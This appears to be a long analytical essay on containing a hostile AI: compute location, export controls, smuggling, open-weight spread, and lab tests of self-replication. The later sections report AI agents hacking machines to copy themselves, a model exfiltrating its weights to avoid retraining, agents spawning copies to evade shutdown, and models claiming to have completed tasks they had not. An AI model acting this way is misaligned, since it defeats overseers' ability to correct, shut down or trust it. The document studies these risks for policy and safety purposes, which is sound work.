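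Suppose a Chinese company rents 2,000 H100 chips to use remotely from Beijing. The chips are in a Singaporean firm's data centre in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. Malaysian law applies to the building, Singaporean law applies to the firm, and American export law applies to the chips because they contain American technology. A dataset organised by location would count all 2,000 chips as Malaysian.

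If the Chinese company's model turned hostile, Malaysian police could enter the building and cut the power. The Singaporean firm could close the account from its own office, probably before the police arrived. American officials have no right to enter the building, but they could threaten to cut off the firm's supply of future chips. The Chinese company could stop the program if it still controlled its account. But the company might also have the weights on a server in China, in which case closing the Johor site would not remove the AI.

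Such arrangements appear to be common. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, a podcast discussion of the American rules, estimates that two-fifths of China's AI compute is rented. If that total consists of chips in China plus those that Chinese companies rent abroad, then China, where 10 percent of the world's compute is located, would be using nearly 17 percent. The true figure could be quite different, because the estimate is ChinaTalk's own and rental contracts are mostly private.

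### American rules on remote access

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they receive the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia therefore needed an American licence for its chips.

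It was less clear whether the rules covered renting. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules because the seller ships nothing to the customer. Under that advice, the Singaporean firm in the example could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese company that couldn't have bought them itself.

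In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule, effective November 19, meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by using data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre outside the United States that gives certain foreign companies access to a large amount of computing power. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

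The limit is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s, so each H100 has about 16,000 points. The 2,000 chips in Johor have about 32 million, well over the limit. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a data centre that already provides more than the limit has 90 days to get a licence, which in this case means until February 17, 2027.

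The Singaporean firm couldn't avoid the rule by dividing the work between two buildings. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share computing resources or workloads, and also covers access through an intermediary. Chips installed years ago can become subject to the rule if their use changes.

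BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for recipients with an American parent company if the supplier reports the transaction. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that before the rule, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. This makes the size of a country's economy a weaker guide to how much computing power an AI could find there.

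McGuire welcomes the rule but points out a large gap, which is that it doesn't apply inside the United States. Chinese companies could switch from renting in Johor to renting in Northern Virginia. This might even help contain a hostile AI, since more of the machines would be under one government's authority, though their users would still be abroad.

The rule may not last. WilmerHale's lawyers note that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law didn't provide that power. A court could take the same view. The rule is also interim, and open to public comment until January 2027. American policy has loosened as well as tightened. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

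The rule would do little against a hostile AI acting alone, because it applies based on the customer's nationality and how much computing power they rent. An AI could rent 5,000 chips through a French company, or 100 through a Chinese one, without needing a licence under the remote-access provision. A supplier that checked only what the law requires might have no reason to suspect either customer.

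### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. That implies China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 13 percent of the world's 15 million, which fits fairly well with the shares from customs records and lists of machines.

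Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. First, it estimated how many chips were diverted from the legal supply chain by collecting allegations from 2024 and 2025, then adjusting for false or exaggerated claims and for unreported cases. Second, it estimated how many chips were resold in China, based on the number of sellers and how much they sell. Smugglers have to divert and resell every chip, so the two results should match, and they do largely overlap. But the estimates aren't fully independent, because some sources describe both the diversion and the resale sides of the same trade. The adjustment for unreported cases is also partly guesswork, which helps explain the wide range.

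China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of exports to China. Isabel Juniewicz writes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that this gap of more than 3 billion dollars is consistent with smuggling. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

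*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled over the same two years, equivalent to one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026. This is a count of chips, so it isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents, but both imply very large-scale smuggling.

A hostile AI would not automatically be able to use smuggled chips, since the people who paid for them want them for their own work. Smuggled chips matter for containment because governments may not know where they are. Barnett notes that they may lack the financial and supply records that investigators would normally follow. Epoch AI's low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, almost 9 percent of the world's stock at the start of 2026. A government that had to account for every machine that could run a dangerous model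 would start with a very poor list.

### How large one state's share can be

The concentration of chips supports the location claim, at least for an AI that needs enormous computing power. Most of the suitable sites are in the United States, whose government could inspect them all without another country's permission.

But this also means that a hostile AI confined to the United States could have more computing power than all its opponents together. If computing power is the resource that counts, the earlier formula, (1 − *s*)/*s*, means that an AI with China's 10 percent of the world's total would have to be nine times as effective as everyone else to keep up. With America's 72 percent, it would need to be only 0.39 times as effective.

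An AI is unlikely to seize every chip in the United States, because the chips belong to many companies with separate networks and staff. A takeover of one company is easier to imagine. The five largest owners each have, on average, about 14 percent of the world's AI compute, so an AI that controlled all of an average owner's machines would have more compute than China has. Those machines would be in several countries, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run data centres on more than one continent. For an AI that starts inside a cloud company, the limits of the company's network may matter more than national borders.

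The rest of the world would have a considerable advantage because it makes the chips. A few factories produce almost all advanced AI chips, and nearly all of those chips are packaged in Taiwan. According to Epoch AI's latest figures, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Suppose other countries stopped all chip deliveries to the United States, and their own 28 percent of capacity grew at that rate while the American 72 percent stayed the same. After one year they would have 0.28 × 2.6 = 0.73 of the original world total, slightly more than the United States.

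This is probably optimistic. American companies design most of the chips and pay for most of the factories' output, so production might fall sharply without them. An AI that understood its position would also have strong reason to act before the year ended, perhaps by attacking the factories. Still, a stock of chips quickly loses relative value while others keep building, so a blockade of new chips would threaten a hostile AI more than a blockade of most other goods.

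### Training needs far more chips than running a copy

The number of chips a hostile AI needs depends heavily on whether it is training a leading model or running one. Barnett puts the number needed for training at 10,000 to 100,000, while a single cluster of only a few chips can run the finished model.

If the world's stock of AI chips is equivalent to 15 million H100s and a hostile AI controls 1 percent of it, the AI has the equivalent of 150,000 H100s. If each copy of the AI needs eight, it can run 18,750 copies. The number of agents could be much higher, since one copy can serve many.

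The time the same chips would take to train a new model is the number of operations in the training run divided by the number of useful operations the chips perform per second. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they reach 35 percent of that speed. The 150,000 chips then perform 150,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 5.25 × 10^19 useful operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take about 9.5 million seconds, or 110 days.

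The same arithmetic for other numbers of chips gives these results, assuming that all the chips are in one well-connected cluster:

| H100-equivalents | What the number corresponds to | Copies at 8 chips each | Time for the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | Limit in the new American rule on remote access | 93 | 60 years |
| 1,000 | A small data centre | 125 | 45 years |
| 11,400 | 200 million dollars a year in rent | 1,425 | 4 years |
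| 150,000 | 1 percent of the world's stock | 18,750 | 110 days |
| 1,500,000 | 10 percent, roughly China's share | 187,500 | 11 days |

A limit of 750 chips is therefore a serious obstacle to a company that wants to train a leading model, but an AI could still run several dozen copies of itself within that limit. At two dollars per chip per hour, running one copy on eight chips costs 384 dollars a day, while a training run that uses 150,000 chips for 110 days costs nearly 800 million dollars. A stolen credit card might pay for a copy until its owner noticed, but it could hardly pay for a training run.

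Eight chips per copy is only a rough estimate. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, but some leading models take up about 1,000 gigabytes. A model that large would need newer chips with more memory, or 16 H100s, which would halve the number of copies. The training run is also only an example. Training a model that took ten times as many operations would make every time in the table ten times as long, but the number of copies of the AI's present model would stay the same.

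The stock of chips is also growing. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's more recent analysis finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the total stock grows 2.6-fold during 2026, it will reach about 39 million H100-equivalents. One percent of that would run 48,750 copies of the AI or complete the training run in 42 days. An AI with a fixed share of the world's chips therefore becomes more dangerous each year as the stock grows.

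These numbers are far below Karnofsky's several hundred million copies, partly because he was describing a company in 2036. The computing power used to train that company's AI, spread over a year, would equal about 32 million H100s running at full speed, or twice the world stock in January 2026. At recent growth rates, the world stock will pass that level long before 2036, though one company would still have to own a large part of it.

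### Why scattered chips are worse for training

Training a model would take longer if the chips were spread across many places. After each training step, the chips have to combine their results into a single update to the model's weights, and usually none can begin the next step until the update arrives. If the model is 1,000 gigabytes and the update is the same size, sending it once over an internet connection of one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or more than two hours. In a training run with 100,000 such steps, the transfers alone would take about 25 years. Inside a data centre, the connections are hundreds of times faster, and the chips can split the update across thousands of connections.

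Engineers can reduce the problem by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. With the slowdowns in the simulation that Zanichelli cited to Ricón, 150,000 chips would need 143 to 386 days instead of 110. But an AI using thousands of hijacked servers would probably do much worse, because they would be on ordinary connections and it would lose some whenever an owner noticed.

Running copies is different because each group of eight chips works by itself. The copies could do nearly as much in 18,750 separate buildings as in one, since they would only have to send each other messages and files. An AI that spread out to avoid a shutdown would therefore lose little of its ability to act, but much of its ability to train a more powerful successor unless it also had a large site, which governments would find more easily.

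This difference offers less protection as training methods improve. Estimates collected by Barnett suggest that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, the run that takes 45 years on 1,000 chips would take 15 years with the methods available a year later, and less than two years with those available three years later. At the fast end, it would take nine months after a single year of progress. Barnett warns that a hostile AI good enough at AI research would not have to wait for people to find these methods, because its running copies could look for them on the chips they already had.

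## Open-weight models and how quickly capability spreads

Chips limit how many copies of a model can run, but access to the model depends on who has the weights, and it spreads if a company publishes them or somebody steals them. A developer in another country may also build an equally capable model, which would spread the capability without anyone copying the weights.

### What publication makes permanent

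Suppose a company posts a new model on a public website, and within days people in forty countries have downloaded it. The company then discovers that the model can help people plan serious attacks. The company can take down its own page and ask other websites to remove their copies, but it can't delete the copies on private disks, and it doesn't know who has most of them. Its government could ban possession of the model, but every other country would have to pass and enforce its own law.

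Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Running a model takes chips and electricity, which investigators may be able to trace, but storing it requires only the drive. An owner could keep a copy for years and run it after investigators had stopped looking.

Publishing a model's weights also ends most of the developer's control over how people use it, as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, block harmful requests, ban customers, fix weak safeguards and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this when people run the weights on their own machines. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before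 releasing it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

UK AISI's testers met little resistance when they gave hacking tasks to recent open models. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sometimes refused, but a few repeat attempts overcame the refusals.

### Proving that a model is gone

Barnett says that verifying that a model's weights have been deleted is an unsolved problem, even if the developer never published the model. Training creates many copies, because the developer runs the model on many chips at once and saves intermediate versions. Even if inspectors checked a complete log of these copies and watched the developer erase each one, they couldn't rule out that somebody had extracted the weights earlier. The developer would have the best opportunity to do this, and a motive, since the model is valuable.

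This creates a problem of trust between states. Suppose two rival countries each have a dangerous model and agree to delete them because both would prefer a world without such models. Neither can prove to the other that it has erased every copy, and a country that does erase everything will be at a disadvantage if the other has cheated. Both therefore have a reason to hide a copy. A government that had just stopped a hostile AI on its territory would have similar trouble convincing its neighbours that the danger was over.

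Containment does not require deleting the model, so governments could monitor the chips that might run it. Barnett recommends that they at least monitor what the developer runs and watch for attempts to take the weights, but a copy may have left the developer before monitoring began. After a public release, governments would have to monitor every cluster that could run one copy, and a small cluster is enough. Barnett concludes that avoiding training catastrophically dangerous models at all would cost far less.

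### Stolen weights

If someone steals a closed model, the developer loses control of that copy, just as it would by publishing the weights. But a thief, especially a foreign intelligence service, has reason to keep the weights secret and share them with few people. If the authorities discover the theft quickly, they may be able to stop the weights from spreading further, although verifying that nobody had made more copies would be extremely difficult.

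Theft is also harder to prepare for than open publication, which everyone can see. The victim of a theft may go on believing that it has the only copies of its model. A government relying on that belief might shut down every machine it knew about and declare the emergency over while a stolen copy was still running.

The size of the file gives some protection against theft. Suppose a company's security staff would notice any unexplained transfer of more than 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who stayed within that limit would need 100 days to take 1,000 gigabytes. Barnett cites research on using aggressive compression to steal weights, and shrinking the file tenfold would cut the time to 10 days. Keeping a model closed therefore confines it to one country only if the developer's security can stop foreign governments.

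### How far open models trail closed ones

Publishing models spreads the most dangerous abilities only if those models have them, and so far the best open models have trailed the best closed ones. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. They used an index that combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests of AI models). For each day from January 1 to May 28, they measured the lag by taking the best open model available and counting back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

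This method is lenient, because an open model can count as having caught up with an older closed model even if it is probably slightly weaker. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model to have a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. They also warn that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their most capable closed models.

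UK AISI measured only hacking ability and found that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. UK AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this task, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

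In UK AISI's tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months, so the gap has narrowed on these tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, draws the same conclusion in his newsletter, *Import AI 465* (2026). But he also suspects that open models are worse at applying their skills to unfamiliar problems, which would explain why they fell further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks.

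*How far behind are open models* (2026) gives some support to this suspicion. It uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models take to pass a given score after a closed model first does. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. The gap was smallest in January 2025 and then grew. UK AISI found the opposite trend, though the benchmarks cover different skills. The private figure may be too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them badly.

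More recent estimates are in the same range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, using METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates that on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

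### Why a lag in months does not measure danger

Neither Epoch AI's estimate nor UK AISI's shows how dangerous open models are in general. Epoch AI's index is an average, so an open model that matches a closed one overall could still be far behind it, or ahead of it, in the one skill that a particular disaster would require. UK AISI cautions that its hacking results support no inference about other abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.

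How much a lag matters also depends on what the closed model can do. An open model four months behind would be harmless if the closed model were harmless, but an emergency if the closed model could design a pandemic virus. Neither estimate measures what a model would try to do if it had the chance, which matters a great deal if the worry is an AI with hostile goals of its own.

The lag may also change suddenly when closed models improve in jumps. In April 2026, UK AISI saw two of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It doesn't claim that open models will repeat them on the same schedule. In July it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model significantly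 below the latest closed ones. For example, TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in 41 tasks involving flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest models managed it in 20 on average.

The American closed models in that comparison ran with their safeguards off, but the public gets them with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, and Moonshot has since released the weights. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger closed model that refuses. For that person, open models are less far behind in practice than the test scores suggest.

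### Spread without copying

Even if every developer stopped publishing and nobody stole anything, dangerous capabilities would still spread, because the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. How quickly they spread depends heavily on whether that requirement falls 3-fold or 60-fold a year, the two ends of Barnett's range. The table starts with a model that takes 150,000 H100 chips 110 days to train and shows how many chips could later train an equally capable model in the same time.

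| Years later | Chips needed if requirements fall 3-fold a year | Chips needed if they fall 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 16,667 | 42 |
| 3 | 5,556 | 1 |
| 5 | 617 | 1 |

The new American rule on remote access applies from about 750 H100s. A developer could train this model below that limit after nearly five years at the slow rate, or less than 16 months at the fast rate. Barnett thinks controls on computing power would probably be unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could ever train a catastrophically dangerous model. At the fast rate, that would happen within a few years, but this rate is the top of a wide range, and progress could slow.

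Epoch AI's data on individual models give a rough check. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took 3.3 × 10^24 and scored higher on the index. It used 6.4 times less computing power 21 months later, a fall of at least 2.8-fold a year, which is close to the slow rate. Some of the reduction may come from training on text written by stronger models, which requires those models to exist already.

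Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, one of the best open models of January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. If H100s again reach 35 percent of their full speed, 750 of them could repeat that training run in about eight and a half months. This excludes the experiments a developer would have to do first, but it suggests that a company or government with modest computing power could train a similar model if it had the data and the skilled staff.

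### Who publishes strong models

China has the largest group of companies near the open-weight frontier. When CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were developing models at that frontier. American and European companies also publish strong open-weight models. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in the same week that Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The table gives a recent example from each of nine developers.

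| Country | Developer | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| China | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) |
| China | Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
| China | DeepSeek | V4-Pro (April 2026) |
| China | Alibaba | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) |
| China | Baidu | A lower-cost model (November 2026) |
| United States | Amazon | Ergo (2026) |
| United States | Google DeepMind | Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) |
| United States | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) |
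| France | Mistral | Large 4 (November 2026) |

Open-weight models differ a lot in ability, and other countries have released weaker ones. An institute in the United Arab Emirates published Falcon-40B in 2023. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

Any one of these developers can make a dangerous model available everywhere, so such models stay closed only if all of them hold back. If each of the nine independently had a 90 percent chance of withholding a dangerous model, the chance that all nine would do so would be 0.9^9, or about 39 percent. This calculation is only illustrative, because real developers watch each other and would probably react to a disaster elsewhere, but it does show that the least cautious developer matters more than the average one.

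Governments could reduce the number of separate decisions. Eight of the nine current developers are in China or the United States, so an agreement between those two countries would cover nearly all of them. Mozilla reports that the American government debated a ban of its own on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Many more organisations could host a dangerous model than could develop one. A university, a bank or a criminal group needs only the model's weights and enough chips to run one copy. If a government shut down a hostile AI built on published weights, people in other countries could start the same model the next day. The new copy would be hostile too if the hostility came from the weights, but not necessarily if the first copy had been following a criminal's orders.

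### The operation against Taiwan

In July 2026, attackers used freely available software to run a largely automated hacking operation against Taiwan's government. Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company, found an online archive of 1,395 files that the attackers' AI agents had used. It described the operation on August 12 without naming the victim, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan. According to the technology news site Tom's Hardware, up to eight agents worked at once over four days in early July. They mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They also targeted Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies and some government suppliers.

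Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on August 13 that it had detected AI-assisted attacks on government agencies in July and said the agencies had dealt with them. Its cybersecurity institute started issuing warnings on July 20, about two weeks after the operation that Dream described, assuming Taiwan and Dream were describing the same one. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Dream declined Reuters' request for the underlying data. Much of the detail therefore depends on one company that sells protection against such attacks.

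Nobody has firmly identified the attackers. Dream did not name a group or country, but it saw a high probability of a connection to China because the operators wrote to each other in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. This is fairly weak evidence, since people elsewhere also use the script and an attacker could adopt it to mislead investigators. The ministry said only that the attacks came from overseas.

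Accounts also differ on how independent the agents were. Dream's researchers called the attack autonomous from end to end, while the ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents. Cris Thomas, a security specialist at Semgrep, told Reuters that somebody still had to choose the target and set the objective. In this operation, therefore, people directed AI against a government, and there is no sign that they lost control of the agents.

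The attackers built their tool on Hermes and OpenClaw, two open-source programs that let a model carry out long tasks, but the model itself is separate, and Dream could not determine which one they used. The case therefore does not prove that open-weight models are dangerous. The developer of a closed model could have shut down the attackers' account if it had noticed the misuse, but an open model on the attackers' own machines would probably have been outside Taiwan's jurisdiction.

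### What defenders gain from the lag

The most capable models are mostly closed. According to Mozilla, the top four models on a widely used index of AI ability on September 1, 2026 were closed, and the next four were open. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight major models released between November 9 and 18, all closed. One was from Alibaba, which has published the weights of many earlier models. This suggests that a company may stop publishing its best models when it has more to lose.

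Developers can use the lag to give defenders a head start. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, a version of its leading model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI has limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox during testing. If Firefox's developers fix these before open models can find them, attackers can't exploit the flaws against anyone who has installed the update.

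UK AISI describes the lag as a short window for preparation. Four months may be enough to fix a browser, but many hospitals and power companies take longer to replace old equipment. Defenders also have this head start only if the attacker is using an open model. If the hostile AI were the newest closed model, defenders would have to fight it with older or weaker systems, unless they could trust another copy of the same model.

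Open models also have advantages for defence. A hospital investigating an attack can run one on its own computers, without sending patient records to a foreign company. UK AISI points out that no provider can change or withdraw a model that its users run themselves, which makes it a dependable basis for other work. Emergency services that relied on a foreign closed model could lose access to it if the developer's government ordered a shutdown.

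Safety researchers benefit too, because some research requires direct access to the weights. UK AISI's Model Transparency team relies on such access for part of its work. If an open-weight model turned hostile, researchers in any country could run an isolated copy and look for weaknesses without the developer's permission. With a closed model, only the developer and people it gave access to could do this.

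## Laboratory tests of AI systems copying themselves to new machines

A person can bring a model to another country by downloading it, stealing it or renting chips there. A model could also get there without human help if an AI agent can break into a foreign computer and install a working copy. For several years researchers tested the separate skills this would take, and since 2025 some have had agents attempt the whole task.

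### Ability and inclination

A working copy needs the model's weights, the program that lets the model use tools, and a set of instructions. A typical replication test gives an agent one machine to start from and another to reach. The attempt succeeds if the second machine is then running a model that answers requests. Some tests also require the copy to copy itself, which is harder because a copy that can answer questions may still fail at a long task.

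In most of these tests, researchers tell the agent to replicate and see whether it can, so the results don't show whether it would try without instructions. An agent that is able to replicate but not inclined to is dangerous mainly when a person orders it to spread.

There is much less evidence on whether AI systems would try to copy themselves than on whether they can. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that trained Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to obey harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without those documents. So the inclination can appear, at least when researchers design a situation to provoke it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found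 no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

### Testing the skills separately

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, divides replication into four abilities. An agent must obtain its own weights, acquire money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep the copies running for a long time without people regaining control. The institute wrote 20 families of tasks to measure these abilities and ran them in a closed environment, with simulated services such as cloud providers.

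The score is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. The best of the seven models tested, which Air and colleagues identify as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored over 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it scored over 50 percent on only nine families.

This scoring is generous. If a model has a probability *q* of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *q*)^10, which passes 50 percent when *q* is about 6.7 percent. An AI that had to complete four steps at that rate, with one try at each, would succeed about once in 50,000 attempts. Claude's real rates were probably much higher on many tasks, and an agent outside a test could often try again. But some mistakes, such as setting off an alarm, might prevent any further tries.

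The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at the kind of identity check that financial companies use, though the institute expected later models to do much better. They also struggled to get past realistic protections for model weights and to set up copies that would keep running. Some low scores may understate what the models could do, because a few models noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, and others claimed to have finished tasks they had not started.

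Failure on these tests is more informative than success. A model that can't perform a necessary step probably can't replicate, but one that performs each step separately may still fail to combine them.

Scores nevertheless rose quickly. On 11 of the 20 task families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Models did best at the early steps of obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves and keeping their access, so their average score can rise a lot even if one necessary step remains too hard for them.

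### Copying without an instruction to copy

The Shanghai AI Laboratory report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring whether models are inclined to replicate. The researchers put 21 versions of older models in charge of a service running on a cluster of machines and told each to keep the service available. An automatic process then kept shutting down copies of the service. The instructions did not mention replication, but the agent could solve the problem permanently only by setting up a separate copy elsewhere in the cluster.

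Eighteen of the 21 versions launched new copies in at least some runs, but only seven completed what the report calls an "escape". Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, succeeding in 70 percent of runs. Many of the others kept adding copies where the process was shutting them down. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often launched far more copies than it needed and still succeeded in only 20 percent of runs. The success rates are all multiples of ten, so each version probably had only about ten runs, and small differences between the rates mean little.

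These results are weak evidence that the models wanted to survive. A human engineer with the same instructions might well start a second copy of the service. The agents also had permission to use the cluster and never left it, so none of them escaped. An earlier version of the experiment is more worrying, because the threat of a shutdown could lead a model to copy itself even though the researchers had prohibited it.

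### Palisade's experiment

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan and colleagues had an AI agent carry out every step of copying itself to a new machine. One of Alibaba's open models succeeded in 70 percent of attempts, but it already had access to the new machine. Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade had their agent break into the new machine first.

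The researchers ran more than 1,000 trials. They supplied the target machines and gave each one a website with a single, easy security flaw and no other defences. They also told the agent which machine to attack and to install a copy there. The agent had to find the flaw, take control of the machine, transfer the weights and start the model without further help.

Some models refused to take part in some runs. Palisade excludes these refusals from its success rates because it wants to measure what models can do when they try. In the last column, refusals count as failures.

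| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate | Rate with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open) | 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open) | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
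| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The samples are small, so the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at about 22 to 47 percent for Qwen3.6-27B and 65 to 90 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Even so, the improvement from Claude Opus 4 (released in May 2025) to Claude Opus 4.6 (released nine months later) is far too large to be chance.

Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, which rents for one or two dollars an hour. The earlier estimate of eight chips per copy was for a leading model. Many more machines could hold a small model like this one, though each copy would be less capable.

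Because Claude Opus 4.6 is a closed model, the researchers had it install Qwen3.5-122B instead of itself, which it did in 81 percent of runs. Qwen would then have to do any further copying, and it succeeded in only 19 percent of its own runs. A capable closed model could thus start the spread of a weaker open one, but the later copies would have to spread without its help.

Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 30 of 47 runs but left a working copy of itself in only nine. Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after the break-in to practical problems, such as file transfers that took too long and agents that ran out of room for text in their working memory. If that is right, better software around the same model could raise the success rate considerably.

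The researchers tested whether copies could make further copies by starting new runs from machines that an agent had already set up. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 percent of runs against a second target and 6 percent of runs against a third.

The researchers also tested whether the model could copy itself through a chain of machines in four countries. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada, and gave it one instruction. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Each target had a different security flaw. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still able to continue.

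Air and colleagues give no success rate for such chains. If each step had the model's 33 percent success rate from the main test, three successes in a row would happen only about once in 27 attempts. Either the researchers were lucky or the set-up suited the model better than the main test did. The chain proves that such a sequence is possible, but it is little evidence of how often one would work.

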